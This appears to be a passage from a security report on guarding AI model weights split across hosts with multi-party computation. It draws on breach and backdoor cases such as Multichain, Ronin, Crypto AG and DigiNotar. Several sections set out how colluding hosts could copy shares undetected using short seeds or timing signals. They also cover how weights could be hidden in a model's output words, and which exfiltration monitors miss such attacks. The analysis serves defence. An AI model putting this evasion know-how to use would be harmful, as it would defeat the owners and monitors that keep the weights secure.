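| Two tenants in two regions | The same, plus the customer's own staff | Software, central administrators, company | A central administrator or one court order |

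The hypervisor is a shared weakness even when the machines are far apart, because a cloud provider usually runs the same or nearly the same version everywhere. Using two accounts in one region is riskier, since their virtual machines might run on the same physical server.

The key service stores the keys that encrypt customers' data. Cloud providers generally run it separately in each region, and some let customers keep the keys elsewhere. But a server has to decrypt its share to compute on it, so anyone who can read the server's memory can get the share without the key.

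Cloud regions also share some account-management systems. In October 2025, a fault in Amazon's Virginia region interfered with changes to customers' permissions in other regions. A security failure in such central systems can be far worse. ProPublica's *How Microsoft’s “Little Workaround” Created a Major Pentagon Threat* recounts how hackers backed by the Chinese government took about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's Outlook in 2023. A US government review found that the hackers had forged logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key and reached 22 organisations, even though these were separate tenants.

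Keeping the shares separate inside one cloud still stops many ordinary attacks. A thief with the password to one account gets only one share. So does a technician who steals disks from one region, or another customer who escapes the hypervisor on one server. Such attacks are probably more common than attacks by a rogue central administrator.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless say that separate accounts in one data centre don't truly distribute trust, because a malicious employee of the cloud provider could read both parties' memory. Amazon says its current servers give staff no way to log in and read a customer's memory. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon in 2023 and found no gaps in that claim. But Amazon writes the software that keeps its staff out and could change it.

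An owner who trusts one cloud that much also has little reason to use MPC. Liu and colleagues point out that parties who all trust one provider could use a clean room, a service in which the provider combines their data and returns only approved results. The owner of the weights could likewise run the whole model in that cloud's enclaves, which would be far faster than splitting it.

### Multichain

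Multichain ran a bridge between blockchains. Customers deposited one cryptocurrency and received tokens on another blockchain that they could later exchange for the deposit. The keys to the deposits were split into shares on several servers, which signed transactions using MPC. The Singapore High Court's *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024) records the claim of a customer that sued Multichain that its user agreement promised the servers were "incapable of one-person control".

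On May 21, 2023, Chinese police detained Multichain's chief executive, known as Zhaojun, and seized his computers, phones and hardware wallets. His colleagues then found that they could no longer access the servers. Blockworks' *Multichain* reports that the company admitted in July that all the servers ran under his personal cloud account. His family got into the account with information from his home computer and let the engineers in only to fix particular faults.

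On July 7, someone moved more than $127 million out of the bridge. Zhaojun's sister found that somebody had logged in to the cloud account from Kunming, where the company says police arrested Zhaojun. She moved about $220 million of the remaining funds to wallets she controlled, and police also detained her on July 13. DL News' *Crypto bridge Multichain says it’s ceasing operations* reported the next day that the company was closing.

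Nobody has publicly established who took the money. Michael Kong, head of the Fantom Foundation, which sued Multichain as a customer, first suspected the local police. He later told DL News (*Singapore court ruling fans suspicions*) that he couldn't rule out an insider and doubted that the police would have moved the funds that way. A person close to Multichain denied that the team had planned it. Multichain never defended the lawsuit, so the judge relied mainly on Fantom's account of the facts and made no finding about an inside job. He awarded Fantom about $2.2 million. In May 2025 the court ordered Multichain's liquidation, according to ForkLog.

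The MPC itself may have worked perfectly. Each server held only a share, but whoever controlled the cloud account could open every server. That included Zhaojun, anyone with his devices, his sister and presumably the cloud company. In her rescue, his sister was able to move $220 million without anyone else's consent.

Mikko Ohtamaa, a security researcher, told DL News that outsiders could easily have discovered the dependence on one account or legal entity. He said auditors should check the code, who controls the keys, and how likely someone is to seize the keys by force.

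### Ronin

Ronin is a blockchain for Sky Mavis's online game Axie Infinity. In 2022 it had nine validators, which are computers that approve transactions, and its bridge released money if five of them signed. Each validator had its own key instead of a share of one key, but the threshold worked the same way.

Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, and Axie DAO, an organisation for the game's community, ran another. In November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users, Axie DAO let it sign certain transactions on the DAO's behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody cancelled the permission, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*.

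Attackers then tricked one Sky Mavis employee through targeted messages and used that person's access to get into the company's network. There they took control of its four validators and used the old permission to obtain Axie DAO's signature. On March 23, 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the total at around $622 million. Although both withdrawals were on a public blockchain, Sky Mavis noticed only six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw money. The FBI blamed Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea.

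A thief needed five of the nine validators, and could get them by compromising Sky Mavis and any one other operator. Because of the old permission, compromising Sky Mavis alone was enough.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen the low threshold because some validators kept falling behind. After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight, so anyone who controlled its four validators would have needed four others. It also blamed the small number of validators and planned to have more than 100, which would help only if other organisations ran the additional ones.

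### Counting who can reach the shares

An owner could have caught both problems by counting the people who could reach the keys instead of the servers that held them. The same exercise works for weights:

1. List every place where a share exists, including memory, backups and the files the owner used to deal it. Include the dealer's random numbers, which can also expose the weights.
2. For each place, name every person, company and account that can read the share or change the software that handles it.
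3. Follow the permissions. If one account can reset another's password, it can reach everything the other can.
4. Combine the entries that belong to the same person or company, and see how many different shares each can reach before the owner next changes them.

If any entry reaches the threshold, the arrangement fails. The table applies this to an invented example in which hosts A and B hold one share each and both shares are needed to recover the weights.

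| Person or account | Access to A's share | Access to B's share | Reaches the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's storage administrator | Login | None | No |
| Landlord of A's building | Physical access | None | No |
| Firm that repairs both hosts' servers | Physical access | Physical access | Yes |
| Owner's release engineer | Can change A's program | Can change B's program | Yes, unless the hosts review updates |
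| Engineer who moved from A to B | Copy from February | Current login | Only if the shares haven't changed since February |

The owner should then find the smallest group of people or companies that can reach the threshold together. For Multichain, that group had one member. The payments company Ripple describes a system for guarding cryptocurrency in which three of four servers must sign. Ripple runs two and the customer runs two, so a thief needs servers from both companies. Restoring a backup also requires the backup's encryption key and Ripple's cooperation. The system therefore has two independent parties and some spare servers.

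Publishing the operators' names helps outsiders count the separate parties involved. NEAR's *Network & Security Overview* describes a blockchain that splits signing keys among independent operators and publishes a list of those operators. But the list doesn't show who can log in at each operator, and the page describes operators running the same make of enclave, Intel's TDX.

The hardest part is getting honest and complete answers from the hosts. Federal reviewers first asked Microsoft in 2020 for detailed diagrams of how one of its government clouds encrypts data. In late 2024 they still lacked confidence in its security but approved it, according to ProPublica's *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*. The outside firms that help assess such clouds are hired and paid by the companies they assess, so a model owner should hire its own assessors.

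The owner can also test the answers by splitting a worthless model into shares for the same hosts, giving a hired team the access of one contractor or engineer, and seeing whether the team can collect both shares. It should repeat the test whenever a host changes its building, contractors or permissions, since the permission exploited in the Ronin attack had been out of use for only about three months.

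## Why pooling leaves no trace, and what evidence could still surface

Even an owner who knows who can access each share may not notice when one of those people copies it. MPC doesn't help detect this, because hosts that pool their shares still send the right messages.

In the earlier example, the owner split the weight 37 into 82 for host A and 55 for host B. To multiply the weight by a hidden input, the hosts send each other 17 and 97, then work out their shares of the answer. If A has already mailed B a disk containing the 82, the hosts still send 17 and 97, and the customer still gets the right answer. Each message depends only on the shares, the inputs and the random numbers, and copying a share changes none of them.

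Dziembowski and colleagues allow one exception, which is that the dealer (here, the owner of the weights) could detect pooling if it could read an unprotected channel between the hosts. But hosts encrypt their link, and even if they let the owner read everything on it, they could pool over another one.

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, tried to stop players in games such as poker from secretly telling each other their cards. Private channels would make such messages undetectable, so the protocol allows only public broadcasts during play. Players could still hide messages in a broadcast wherever they have a random choice to make, so the protocol settles all the random choices before it deals the cards. After that, each move has only one valid message.

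This works because the players can't talk to each other during the game. They can talk afterwards, when the cards no longer matter, but a share is just as useful to a thief after the run as during it. Lepinski and colleagues also don't rule out physical signals, such as the timing of a message. For a hundred-layer model, hosts exchange messages about 9,300 times per token. If A signalled one bit per exchange by slightly delaying some messages, it could send B 256 bits before the model had produced one token.

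### How much data a thief has to move

At 10 gigabits per second, copying one host's 8-terabyte share of a trillion-parameter model takes 1 hour and 47 minutes. If the owner changes the shares every month, a thief could spread the copying over that month at about 25 megabits per second, roughly the rate of one high-quality video stream. The thief could also copy the share onto a single disk.

The thief needs only part of the share. The earlier example split an input of 4 into 91 and 13, and the last digits, 1 and 3, already add up to 4. If every hidden number is below 10, the other digits are only there to hide it. The same is true in systems like FuseFSS, whose modulus is a power of two. Weights are small compared with the modulus, so two well-chosen bytes out of every eight would probably give a usable copy. That cuts the transfer to 2 terabytes, or 27 minutes at the same speed.

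Some ways of dealing shares shrink it much further. The owner can give A a short random number, called a seed, which A's machine expands into a full share with a standard algorithm. B gets the weights minus that share. *PREAMBLE* (2025), on adding up private data across two servers, describes replacing one share with a seed. *prio 0.17.0* (docs.rs), a public software library for the same purpose, stores one server's share in full and the other's as a seed.

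A 32-byte seed is 64 characters in hexadecimal. Someone at A could copy it onto paper or read it over the phone, and B could then recover every weight. A monitor that looks for large transfers would not detect this.

*An Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Architecture for Cross-Institutional Collaborative RAG* (2026), which describes how hospitals or banks could search each other's documents, argues that collusion "inevitably leaves severe digital footprints", such as unusual communication records. That may be true of an 8-terabyte transfer between two companies that normally exchange little data. It is much less convincing for cryptographic keys, the paper's own example of what colluders would share, because a key is as short as a seed. Two hosts that run a model together also have engineers who talk every day, so contact between them would not look unusual.

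The owner can close this gap by sending A the full random share and never the seed. It can even generate the share from a seed on its own premises, because nobody can work backwards from the share to the seed. But it has to treat two other kinds of random numbers in the same way:

- **Masks for multiplication.** The hosts hide the weight of 37 by subtracting 20, which they hold as shares, say 63 at A and 57 at B. Both see the result, 17. If A's 63 comes from a seed, A can send B that seed, and B can add 63, 57 and 17 to get 37.
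- **Monthly changes to the shares.** If A computes its changes from a seed, an accomplice who copied A's share once can keep it up to date with 32 bytes a month.

Sending fresh 8-terabyte shares every month takes the owner only a few hours on a fast line. Full-length masks take far longer to send, because every run uses new ones.

A seed helps a thief most when the two hosts pool their shares themselves. If they instead sell their shares to an outsider, B still has to get its long share out of the building.

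### Watching what leaves the building

A host has to let some data out to send customers their answers. An attacker who controls an ordinary inference server can hide data in those answers by choosing between equally plausible words, so that each choice encodes part of a secret.

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose replaying customers' prompts on a trusted machine that uses the same random numbers, then looking for words it wouldn't have chosen. Some differences are innocent, since rounding on different chips can change the result when two words are almost equally likely. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the check cut the data an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the traffic, with fewer than 1% false alarms. For a one-terabyte model, they estimate that this would lengthen a theft from about a day to more than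 200 days.

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, add up weak evidence over many answers while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. Their monitor caught every attacker who didn't know the server's random numbers, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew them could change only close choices, and on one of four models the monitor missed that attacker in all 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers, even at 0.03 bits per token.

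At that rate, leaking an 8-terabyte share would take about 2 quadrillion tokens, which is impractical. A 32-byte seed would need about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers as long as those in that test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues likewise conclude, in general terms, that their monitor can slow the theft of weights but can't stop small secrets from getting out.

This attack suits a server that holds the whole model. An MPC host sees only shares, so it can't tell which words would look plausible. But if it has a private link to the other host, it doesn't need the customers' answers.

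### Logs and people

Access logs are more useful for catching a dishonest employee than a dishonest company. If an engineer attaches a disk to a server or takes a snapshot of its memory, the host's log may show when this happened and under whose login. But the MPC program reads the share constantly, so a log of reads alone is weak evidence of misuse. A company that decided to collude could edit its own records. The owner can make that harder by having each host send its log entries to an outside party as it writes them, but the host still decides which events to record.

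People are the most useful source, because someone who took part can explain what happened and name the others. The chance of a report depends on how many people know. If we guess that each has a 2% chance of talking in a given year, a secret known to ten people has an 18% chance of coming out that year, compared with 4% for a secret known to two. A company-wide decision to use a rival's weights would involve engineers, managers and probably lawyers, whereas two engineers could pass on a seed without telling anyone. Rewarding reports may make each person more likely to talk, but it doesn't increase the number of people who know.

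The owner can also look for dishonest staff instead of waiting for a report. With the host's agreement, it could hire someone to pose as a buyer and offer employees money for a share. Anyone who accepts has identified themselves before any real theft. This would upset honest staff, and a careful thief might suspect a trap, but that suspicion would also make thieves warier of real offers.

### Recognising a stolen model

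The weights may surface later, either as files or inside a competing product. Further training changes the weights, but researchers can still recognise the model from patterns in them. *SELF* (2025) describes a method that recognised 97.9% of related models while wrongly matching 1% of unrelated ones. The method missed one model whose makers had blended in only a little of the original.

A thief who sells access to the model keeps the files hidden, so the owner has to judge from the model's answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) ask the suspect model 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original confidently gives an unusual wrong answer. They ask each question with the options in four different orders and count how often the suspect makes the same mistakes. Their method recognised 87.8% of related models, while four earlier methods recognised 7% to 19% at the same false-match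 rate.

*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) swaps letters in a prompt and compares how the two models' answers change. The method doesn't require any particular kind of question.

| Method | What the tester needs | Related models recognised, at 1% false matches | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SELF* | The weights | 97.9% | 65 models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 160 prompts | 87.8% | 770 pairs from 56 models |
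| Han and colleagues | 200 answers | 40.3% | 149 suspect models |

The tests used different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The models were also small. Zhang and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. A frontier model would get few of their exam questions wrong, so an owner would need harder questions.

Suppose an owner tests 200 models, one of them stolen, using a test with a 1% false-match rate and an 88% chance of catching the stolen model. It should expect about two false matches, so any single match has only about a 30% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on a score alone. Even a true match may not mean theft, because they also count a model as related if a rival trained it on answers it bought legally.

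The owner could instead train the model to give a secret reply to a secret question before splitting the weights. Results after further training differ sharply:

- In *DNF* (2026), a scheme called HashChain fell from working to 0% after two more rounds of training, while another, instructional fingerprinting, stayed at 100%.
- In *KinGuard* (2026), which used up to 52,000 training examples instead of 5,000 per round, training erased what seems to be the same HashChain scheme, and a version of instructional fingerprinting became unreliable.
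- *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads its mark over many answers and reports 100% success after further training and after merging with other models.

In these tests, the thief trains the model for ordinary reasons and isn't trying to remove the mark. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested ten schemes against a thief who knows how each one works but not its secret questions. Tricks such as blocking the model's most likely first words or refusing questions that look like gibberish hid every fingerprint in eight schemes, 94% in the ninth and 65% in the tenth, with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. Zhang and colleagues don't test their method against a thief who tries to evade it.

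All of this depends on the owner being able to query the model. The owner has nothing to test if a rival uses the weights only to improve its own research, or if an intelligence agency runs them privately.

The thief's use of computing is unlikely to reveal much either. A trillion weights at two bytes each would fit in about 22 of the graphics cards that Ma and colleagues used, so a small private copy would not stand out among a laboratory's ordinary machines. Serving millions of customers would take far more, but any company able to do that already has large data centres. A laboratory whose models suddenly improved without a matching training run would deserve attention, though outsiders rarely know how much it spent on training.

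### Which host leaked it

None of these methods shows who leaked the weights. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) explains that proving a model came from a system doesn't identify which participant leaked it. Identifying the leaker requires giving each participant a copy with its own mark.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted the model miqu-1-70b online. Nasery and colleagues note that it was a private model the developer had shared with early customers. The developer was the French company Mistral, whose chief executive said that an employee of one of those customers had leaked a watermarked copy. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped identify the customer.

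Hosts that pool shares all recover the same weights, so an ordinary mark can't show which hosts pooled. If any two of three hosts are enough to recover the weights, the owner could give each pair a slightly different version of the model. A and B would hold shares of one version, B and C of another, and A and C of a third, so a leaked copy would point to one pair. Each host would store two shares, as in the usual arrangement. With only two hosts, the owner could at least mark the split version differently from its master copy, which would show whether a leak came from the owner's own network.

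Marks like these can fail if the thieves have several versions to compare. In *BlackCATT* (2026), participants in joint training received separately marked copies, and ordinary marks weren't enough to trace a leak after participants averaged their copies. A colluding pair would have only one version, but all three hosts together would have three. The owner also has every version and could plant one to frame a pair, so a host could reasonably demand other evidence.

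Cryptographers have also looked for ways to trace the shares themselves. In *Traceable Secret Sharing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024) consider dishonest holders who sell a program that contains their shares and outputs the secret when given enough further shares. Farràs and Guiot (2025), in *Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures*, describe the aim as identifying at least one of the sellers just by using the program, and extend this to arrangements without a simple threshold.

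Tracing could catch a host that offers its share for sale before the buyer has the others. It doesn't help once the thieves have enough shares to reconstruct the secret. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) notes that they can then publish the secret itself, which contains no share to trace.

| Evidence | Does it show a leak? | Does it identify the leaker? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
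| Outgoing traffic | Yes, if someone copies a full share | Usually the host | A seed, or a disk |
| Access logs | Sometimes | An employee, if the host is honest | A host that edits its logs |
| Report by someone involved | Yes | Yes | Very few people knowing |
| Copy of the weights | Yes | Only if the hosts' versions differ | The thief keeps the files private |
| Fingerprint in the answers | It suggests one | No | Deliberate evasion, or no access to the model |
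| Buyer's computing use | Hardly | No | Running the model on a small scale |

### What a quiet year is worth

Nobody has measured how often such evidence appears, because nobody knows how many hosts have pooled shares undetected. Shamis and colleagues assume a 15% chance of detection each year, based on price-fixing cartels, and also try values from 5% to 20% because data on undetected collusion is hard to find. They think the chance could be higher for enclaves, since an attack may leave physical traces.

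The yearly chance of detection is probably lower for pooled shares. A cartel charges prices that customers can see and complain about, whereas the owner is the only party harmed by pooling that the hosts deal with every day. Evidence also gets harder to find as companies delete logs and people move on, so a 15% chance in the first year may be lower in the second. Two things point the other way. The cartel estimate dates from 1991, before the 1993 reform that gave American cartel members a much stronger incentive to confess, and an owner watching two hosts closely may do better than a regulator watching a whole economy.

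Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that its hosts have pooled their shares, and a 15% chance per year of finding out if they have. The chance that the hosts pooled their shares and went undetected for a year is 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.5%, and the chance that they did not pool them is 90%. After a year without any sign of trouble, the chance that they have pooled them is therefore 8.5/98.5, or 8.6%. The next table repeats this calculation for other detection rates, assuming the rate stays the same every year.

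| Chance of finding out each year | Estimate after one quiet year | After five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 7.9% |
| 15% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.3% |

An alarm changes the estimated chance of collusion much more than silence does. If honest hosts set off an alarm in 1% of years and colluding hosts do so in 15%, one alarm raises the estimate from 10% to about 63%. That would justify an expensive investigation, but there would still be more than a one-in-three chance that the hosts are innocent.

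If evidence of pooling has a 15% chance of surfacing each year, it takes between four and five years without any evidence to halve the owner's suspicion. A frontier model will have lost most of its value long before then.

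## Past cases of covertly compromised independent parties

Price-fixing cartels are one guide to how long pooled shares could stay secret. Another is companies that customers believed were independent but someone else controlled. None of the five cases below involves model weights, but each has a known beginning and end.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan and the Vatican. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned it. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes the operation, drawing on classified CIA and BND histories.

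Intelligence agencies gained control of Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in stages. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved. In 1967 the company released a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company for about $5.75 million, each paying half. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which don't require the owner's name to be registered. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement.

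The company sold secure machines to friendly governments and rigged ones to everyone else. The agencies wanted weaknesses that ordinary statistical tests would miss and that could be mistaken for human error if found.

Several people found the weaknesses that the CIA and West German intelligence had built into Crypto AG's machines. In 1977 the company fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, who had apparently repaired Syria's machines without permission. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA worried it couldn't read the messages. The company had built fifty machines with it before managers noticed, and it sold those to banks. In 1982 Argentina suspected that its machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, but a mathematician secretly working for the agencies flew to Buenos Aires and reassured its officials.

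In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Buehler, who knew nothing about the arrangement. After his release he told Swiss reporters about his suspicions, and Frutiger appeared in a television report with his identity hidden. The Baltimore Sun described some of the NSA's dealings with the company in 1995. At least half a dozen countries then cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran resumed buying almost immediately.

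If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, as guessed earlier, there is a 99% chance that at least one of ten people will reveal it within 25 years. Crypto AG fits that guess quite well, since employees were talking by 1994, 24 years after the purchase. But the company's chief executive denied everything on television, and most customers stayed.

*The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), which translates the findings of a parliamentary committee, explains why the Swiss government didn't expose the company. Swiss foreign intelligence learned in 1993 who owned it but told no minister, and used what it learned to read other countries' messages, later with American consent. Federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but couldn't establish the ownership. If the owner of model weights picks a host in a neutral country, that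 country's intelligence service may exploit a compromised host instead of exposing it.

The BND sold its half of Crypto AG to the CIA in 1993 because it feared exposure. It never reported the CIA, even though it no longer received the intelligence. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018. Journalists obtained the secret histories of the operation and reported on them in February 2020.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

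Encryption software needs random numbers that outsiders can't predict. In 2006 the American standards agency, NIST, approved several methods for producing them. The NSA supplied one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, according to slides by NIST's John Kelsey, *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* (2014).

Suppose a generator keeps a hidden number, currently 7, and uses two public numbers, 5 and 10. It raises 5 to the 7th power, divides by 23 and outputs the remainder, 17. It then does the same calculation with 10, and the remainder, 14, becomes the next hidden number. It repeats both steps for each later output.

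The weakness is that 10 is 5 cubed, modulo 23. Anyone who knows this can cube the output, 17, to get 4,913, and divide by 23. The remainder, 14, is the next hidden number, which lets them predict every later output, starting with 13. Someone who doesn't know the exponent 3 would have to work out which power of 5 gives 10, which is easy with tiny numbers but practically impossible at the sizes the real method uses. The real method works with points on an elliptic curve and holds back 16 bits of each output, so an attacker who knows the secret number has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

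In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the two public values in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator designed by the NSA, could know a secret that would let them predict its output. They couldn't show that the NSA knew it. RSA Security had made the generator the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms built into their products, in 2004. It kept that default until September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

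Menn (2013) then reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. RSA denied making a secret contract to include a generator it knew was flawed. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, RSA said that the NSA had "a trusted role" in the industry in 2004. Both accounts could be true if RSA took the money without knowing about the flaw.

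The $10 million payment allows a rare check on the bribe model used earlier. The technology company EMC bought RSA for about $2.1 billion in 2006. A 7.5% loss of that value would be about $158 million, so at a 15% chance of getting caught, the model puts the smallest worthwhile bribe at $28 million. RSA accepted about a third of that. It may have thought discovery was unlikely, but it also would not have asked to be paid for the risk if it believed it was doing its government a reasonable favour.

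NIST's and RSA's endorsements of Dual_EC_DRBG both relied on the NSA, though they appeared independent. The NSA also cited early use of the algorithm inside the government when it argued for NIST's approval. Two hosts of model weights could give similarly false assurance if each accepted software because the other already used it.

Outside advisers later found that NIST had ignored security concerns in 2006, partly because it trusted the NSA too much, according to Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* (2014). NIST dropped the method in April 2014. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) notes that long-standing suspicions had kept it out of wide use.

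Other parties can exploit a weakness built for one government. In December 2015 the network company Juniper disclosed that intruders had planted code in its firewalls. The firewalls used the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG with Juniper's own public value. In 2012 the intruders replaced that value with another, which probably let them decrypt customers' traffic.

### DigiNotar

Browsers check that a website is genuine by looking at its certificate, a digital document signed by a trusted company. DigiNotar was one such company, and it also issued certificates for the Dutch government. Its customers relied on it to sign only for the rightful owners of websites. PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that DigiNotar's management system met the required European standards.

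Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, investigated how an intruder took control of it without anyone's consent:

- **June 17, 2011.** The intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers.
- **July 1.** The intruder reached the part of the network that held the certificate servers, which had no direct connection to the internet, by tunnelling through other machines. The intruder eventually compromised all eight.
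- **July 10.** The intruder issued the first false certificate. The investigators later counted at least 531.
- **July 19.** A routine test showed that some certificates didn't match the company's records. DigiNotar cancelled the ones it found and thought it had contained the problem.
- **August 28.** A Gmail user posted a browser warning about a false certificate for Google on a support forum.

By then someone had used the Google certificate for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

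DigiNotar found the breach 40 days before the public did. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, a statement from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the company didn't promptly tell its customers or the authorities. A host that would owe billions for a leaked share might also delay reporting a breach.

DigiNotar kept its logs on the compromised servers, where the intruder had altered records, so a missing entry proved nothing. The signing keys were in a separate hardware device, but the intruder could use them without extracting them, by sending requests to the device while a key was active. Similarly, an intruder who controlled every host's servers might run a model through the enclaves without reading a share.

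The Gmail user saw a warning only because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. Ordinary checks would have accepted the false certificate. There is no similar extra check to reveal that shares have been copied.

### ANOM

The FBI ran ANOM, an encrypted phone service for criminals. An FBI agent's affidavit, unsealed by a California court in June 2021, describes how the FBI acquired it. In 2018 the FBI closed Phantom Secure, which sold encrypted phones to criminals. A developer working on a rival product, ANOM, offered it to the FBI in the hope of a lighter sentence, and the FBI paid the developer $120,000 plus expenses.

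The developer and the FBI built a master key into the phones that was attached to each message, and the phones sent a hidden copy of every message to a server. Dealers whom criminals already trusted sold the first 50 phones in Australia in October 2018. From October 2019, the FBI received the messages through another country, which journalists later identified as Lithuania, where a court had ordered the server copied. Placing the server abroad did not keep the messages from the FBI, because the foreign government was helping it.

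In March 2021 an anonymous blogger examined an ANOM phone, noticed connections to companies in the Five Eyes countries and called the service a scam. The post soon disappeared. That month police broke up Sky ECC, a larger rival, and ANOM's active users rose from about 3,000 to about 9,000. Criminals had few other services left, just as a model owner has few hosts to choose from.

The operation ended in June 2021, when the foreign court order expired and police in many countries announced more than 800 arrests.

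### Hezbollah's pagers and radios

In 2024 the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah switched many members from smartphones to pagers, which it thought Israel couldn't track. The pagers carried the name of a Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo, which said a Hungarian firm, BAC Consulting, had made them under licence. Citing intelligence officers, The New York Times reported that BAC was a front for Israeli intelligence.

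On September 17, 2024, explosives hidden in Hezbollah's pagers went off across Lebanon. The group's walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. In November, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager operation.

The Washington Post reported that Israel began getting the radios into Lebanon in 2015 and listened through them for nine years. According to Reuters, Hezbollah ran its pagers through airport scanners and noticed that their batteries drained too quickly, but it was still handing them out hours before the attack. The pagers' makers had created websites to give the unfamiliar battery a believable history.

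The reporting relies heavily on unnamed officials, some of whom had reason to advertise their success, so the details are less certain than in the DigiNotar case.

### How long the secrets lasted

| Case | How someone gained control | How long the secret lasted | Earlier warnings | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Secret purchase | 50 years | Engineers, a salesman, newspapers | Leaked histories |
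| Dual_EC_DRBG | NSA design, contract with RSA | 9 years | Public analysis in 2007 | Leaked documents |
| DigiNotar | Break-in | 72 days | The company's own test | A browser check |
| ANOM | Recruited developer | 2 years 8 months | A blog post | The FBI ended it |
| Hezbollah's devices | Front companies | About 9 years | Fast-draining batteries | Israel used them |

Leaked documents revealed two of the five secrets, and the people in control revealed two more. Technical analysis exposed only the DigiNotar compromise, in which the intruder had to show every victim a false certificate. Analysis also nearly exposed Dual_EC_DRBG, but it showed only that the NSA could have planted a backdoor, and RSA didn't act until the leak six years later.

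The five secrets lasted about 71 years in total, and outsiders ended three of them against the controllers' wishes. That is a rate of about 4% a year, much lower than the 15% estimated from cartels. The 4% is crude because Crypto AG accounts for 50 of the 71 years, and without it the rate is about 10%. At a rate of 5%, the smallest worthwhile bribe is less than a third of what it is at 15%.

In every case someone noticed something wrong before the compromise was exposed, but those in charge had an innocent explanation or the customers didn't look further. Proof may take decades to emerge, so a model owner can agree with its hosts in advance on how to respond to a credible warning, such as with an outside investigation and new shares for different hosts.

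### The cases nobody knows about

All of this evidence comes from cases that were exposed. It leaves out companies that are still secretly controlled and companies that stayed honest, so it can't show how often a trusted party is compromised.

Counting only exposed cases also makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Suppose someone took control of ten companies 20 years ago. Five are careless, with a 30% chance of exposure each year, and five are careful, with a 1% chance. By now all five careless companies would almost certainly have been exposed, but only about one of the careful ones. A historian would find about six cases, most of them exposed within a few years, and might conclude that such secrets don't last, even though about four of the ten would still be hidden.

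The bias can also be in the opposite direction, because people remember remarkable cases. A 50-year operation gets books and documentaries, while a dishonest supplier caught after a month may not make the news. The 4% estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

Switzerland had at least three makers of encryption machines. The CIA and the BND owned Crypto AG. Omnisec sold weakened devices to Swiss agencies and at least two private companies, including the bank UBS, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF. According to the BND's history, an "American" took over the third, Gretag, which later closed. Nobody has publicly shown who was behind Omnisec or Gretag. Spies had an unusually strong reason to target these companies, so the pattern is weak evidence about ordinary suppliers, but hosts of a frontier model would also be unusually attractive targets.

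### How far weight hosts resemble these companies

Most of these operations needed control of only one party. A browser accepts a certificate from any authority on its list, so breaking into DigiNotar was enough to impersonate Google. But when weights are split so that every share is needed to reconstruct them, one honest host is enough to protect them. If two hosts each had a 10% chance of secretly working for the same government, and the chances were independent, the chance that both did would be 1%.

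The Swiss companies give reason to doubt that the two hosts would be compromised independently. After the BND left, Miller reports, the CIA secretly bought a second encryption firm and propped up a third. A government that wants a secret badly enough to corrupt one supplier may also try to corrupt its competitors. If success with one host gave the government a 50% chance with the other, the chance of compromising both would rise from 1% to 5%.

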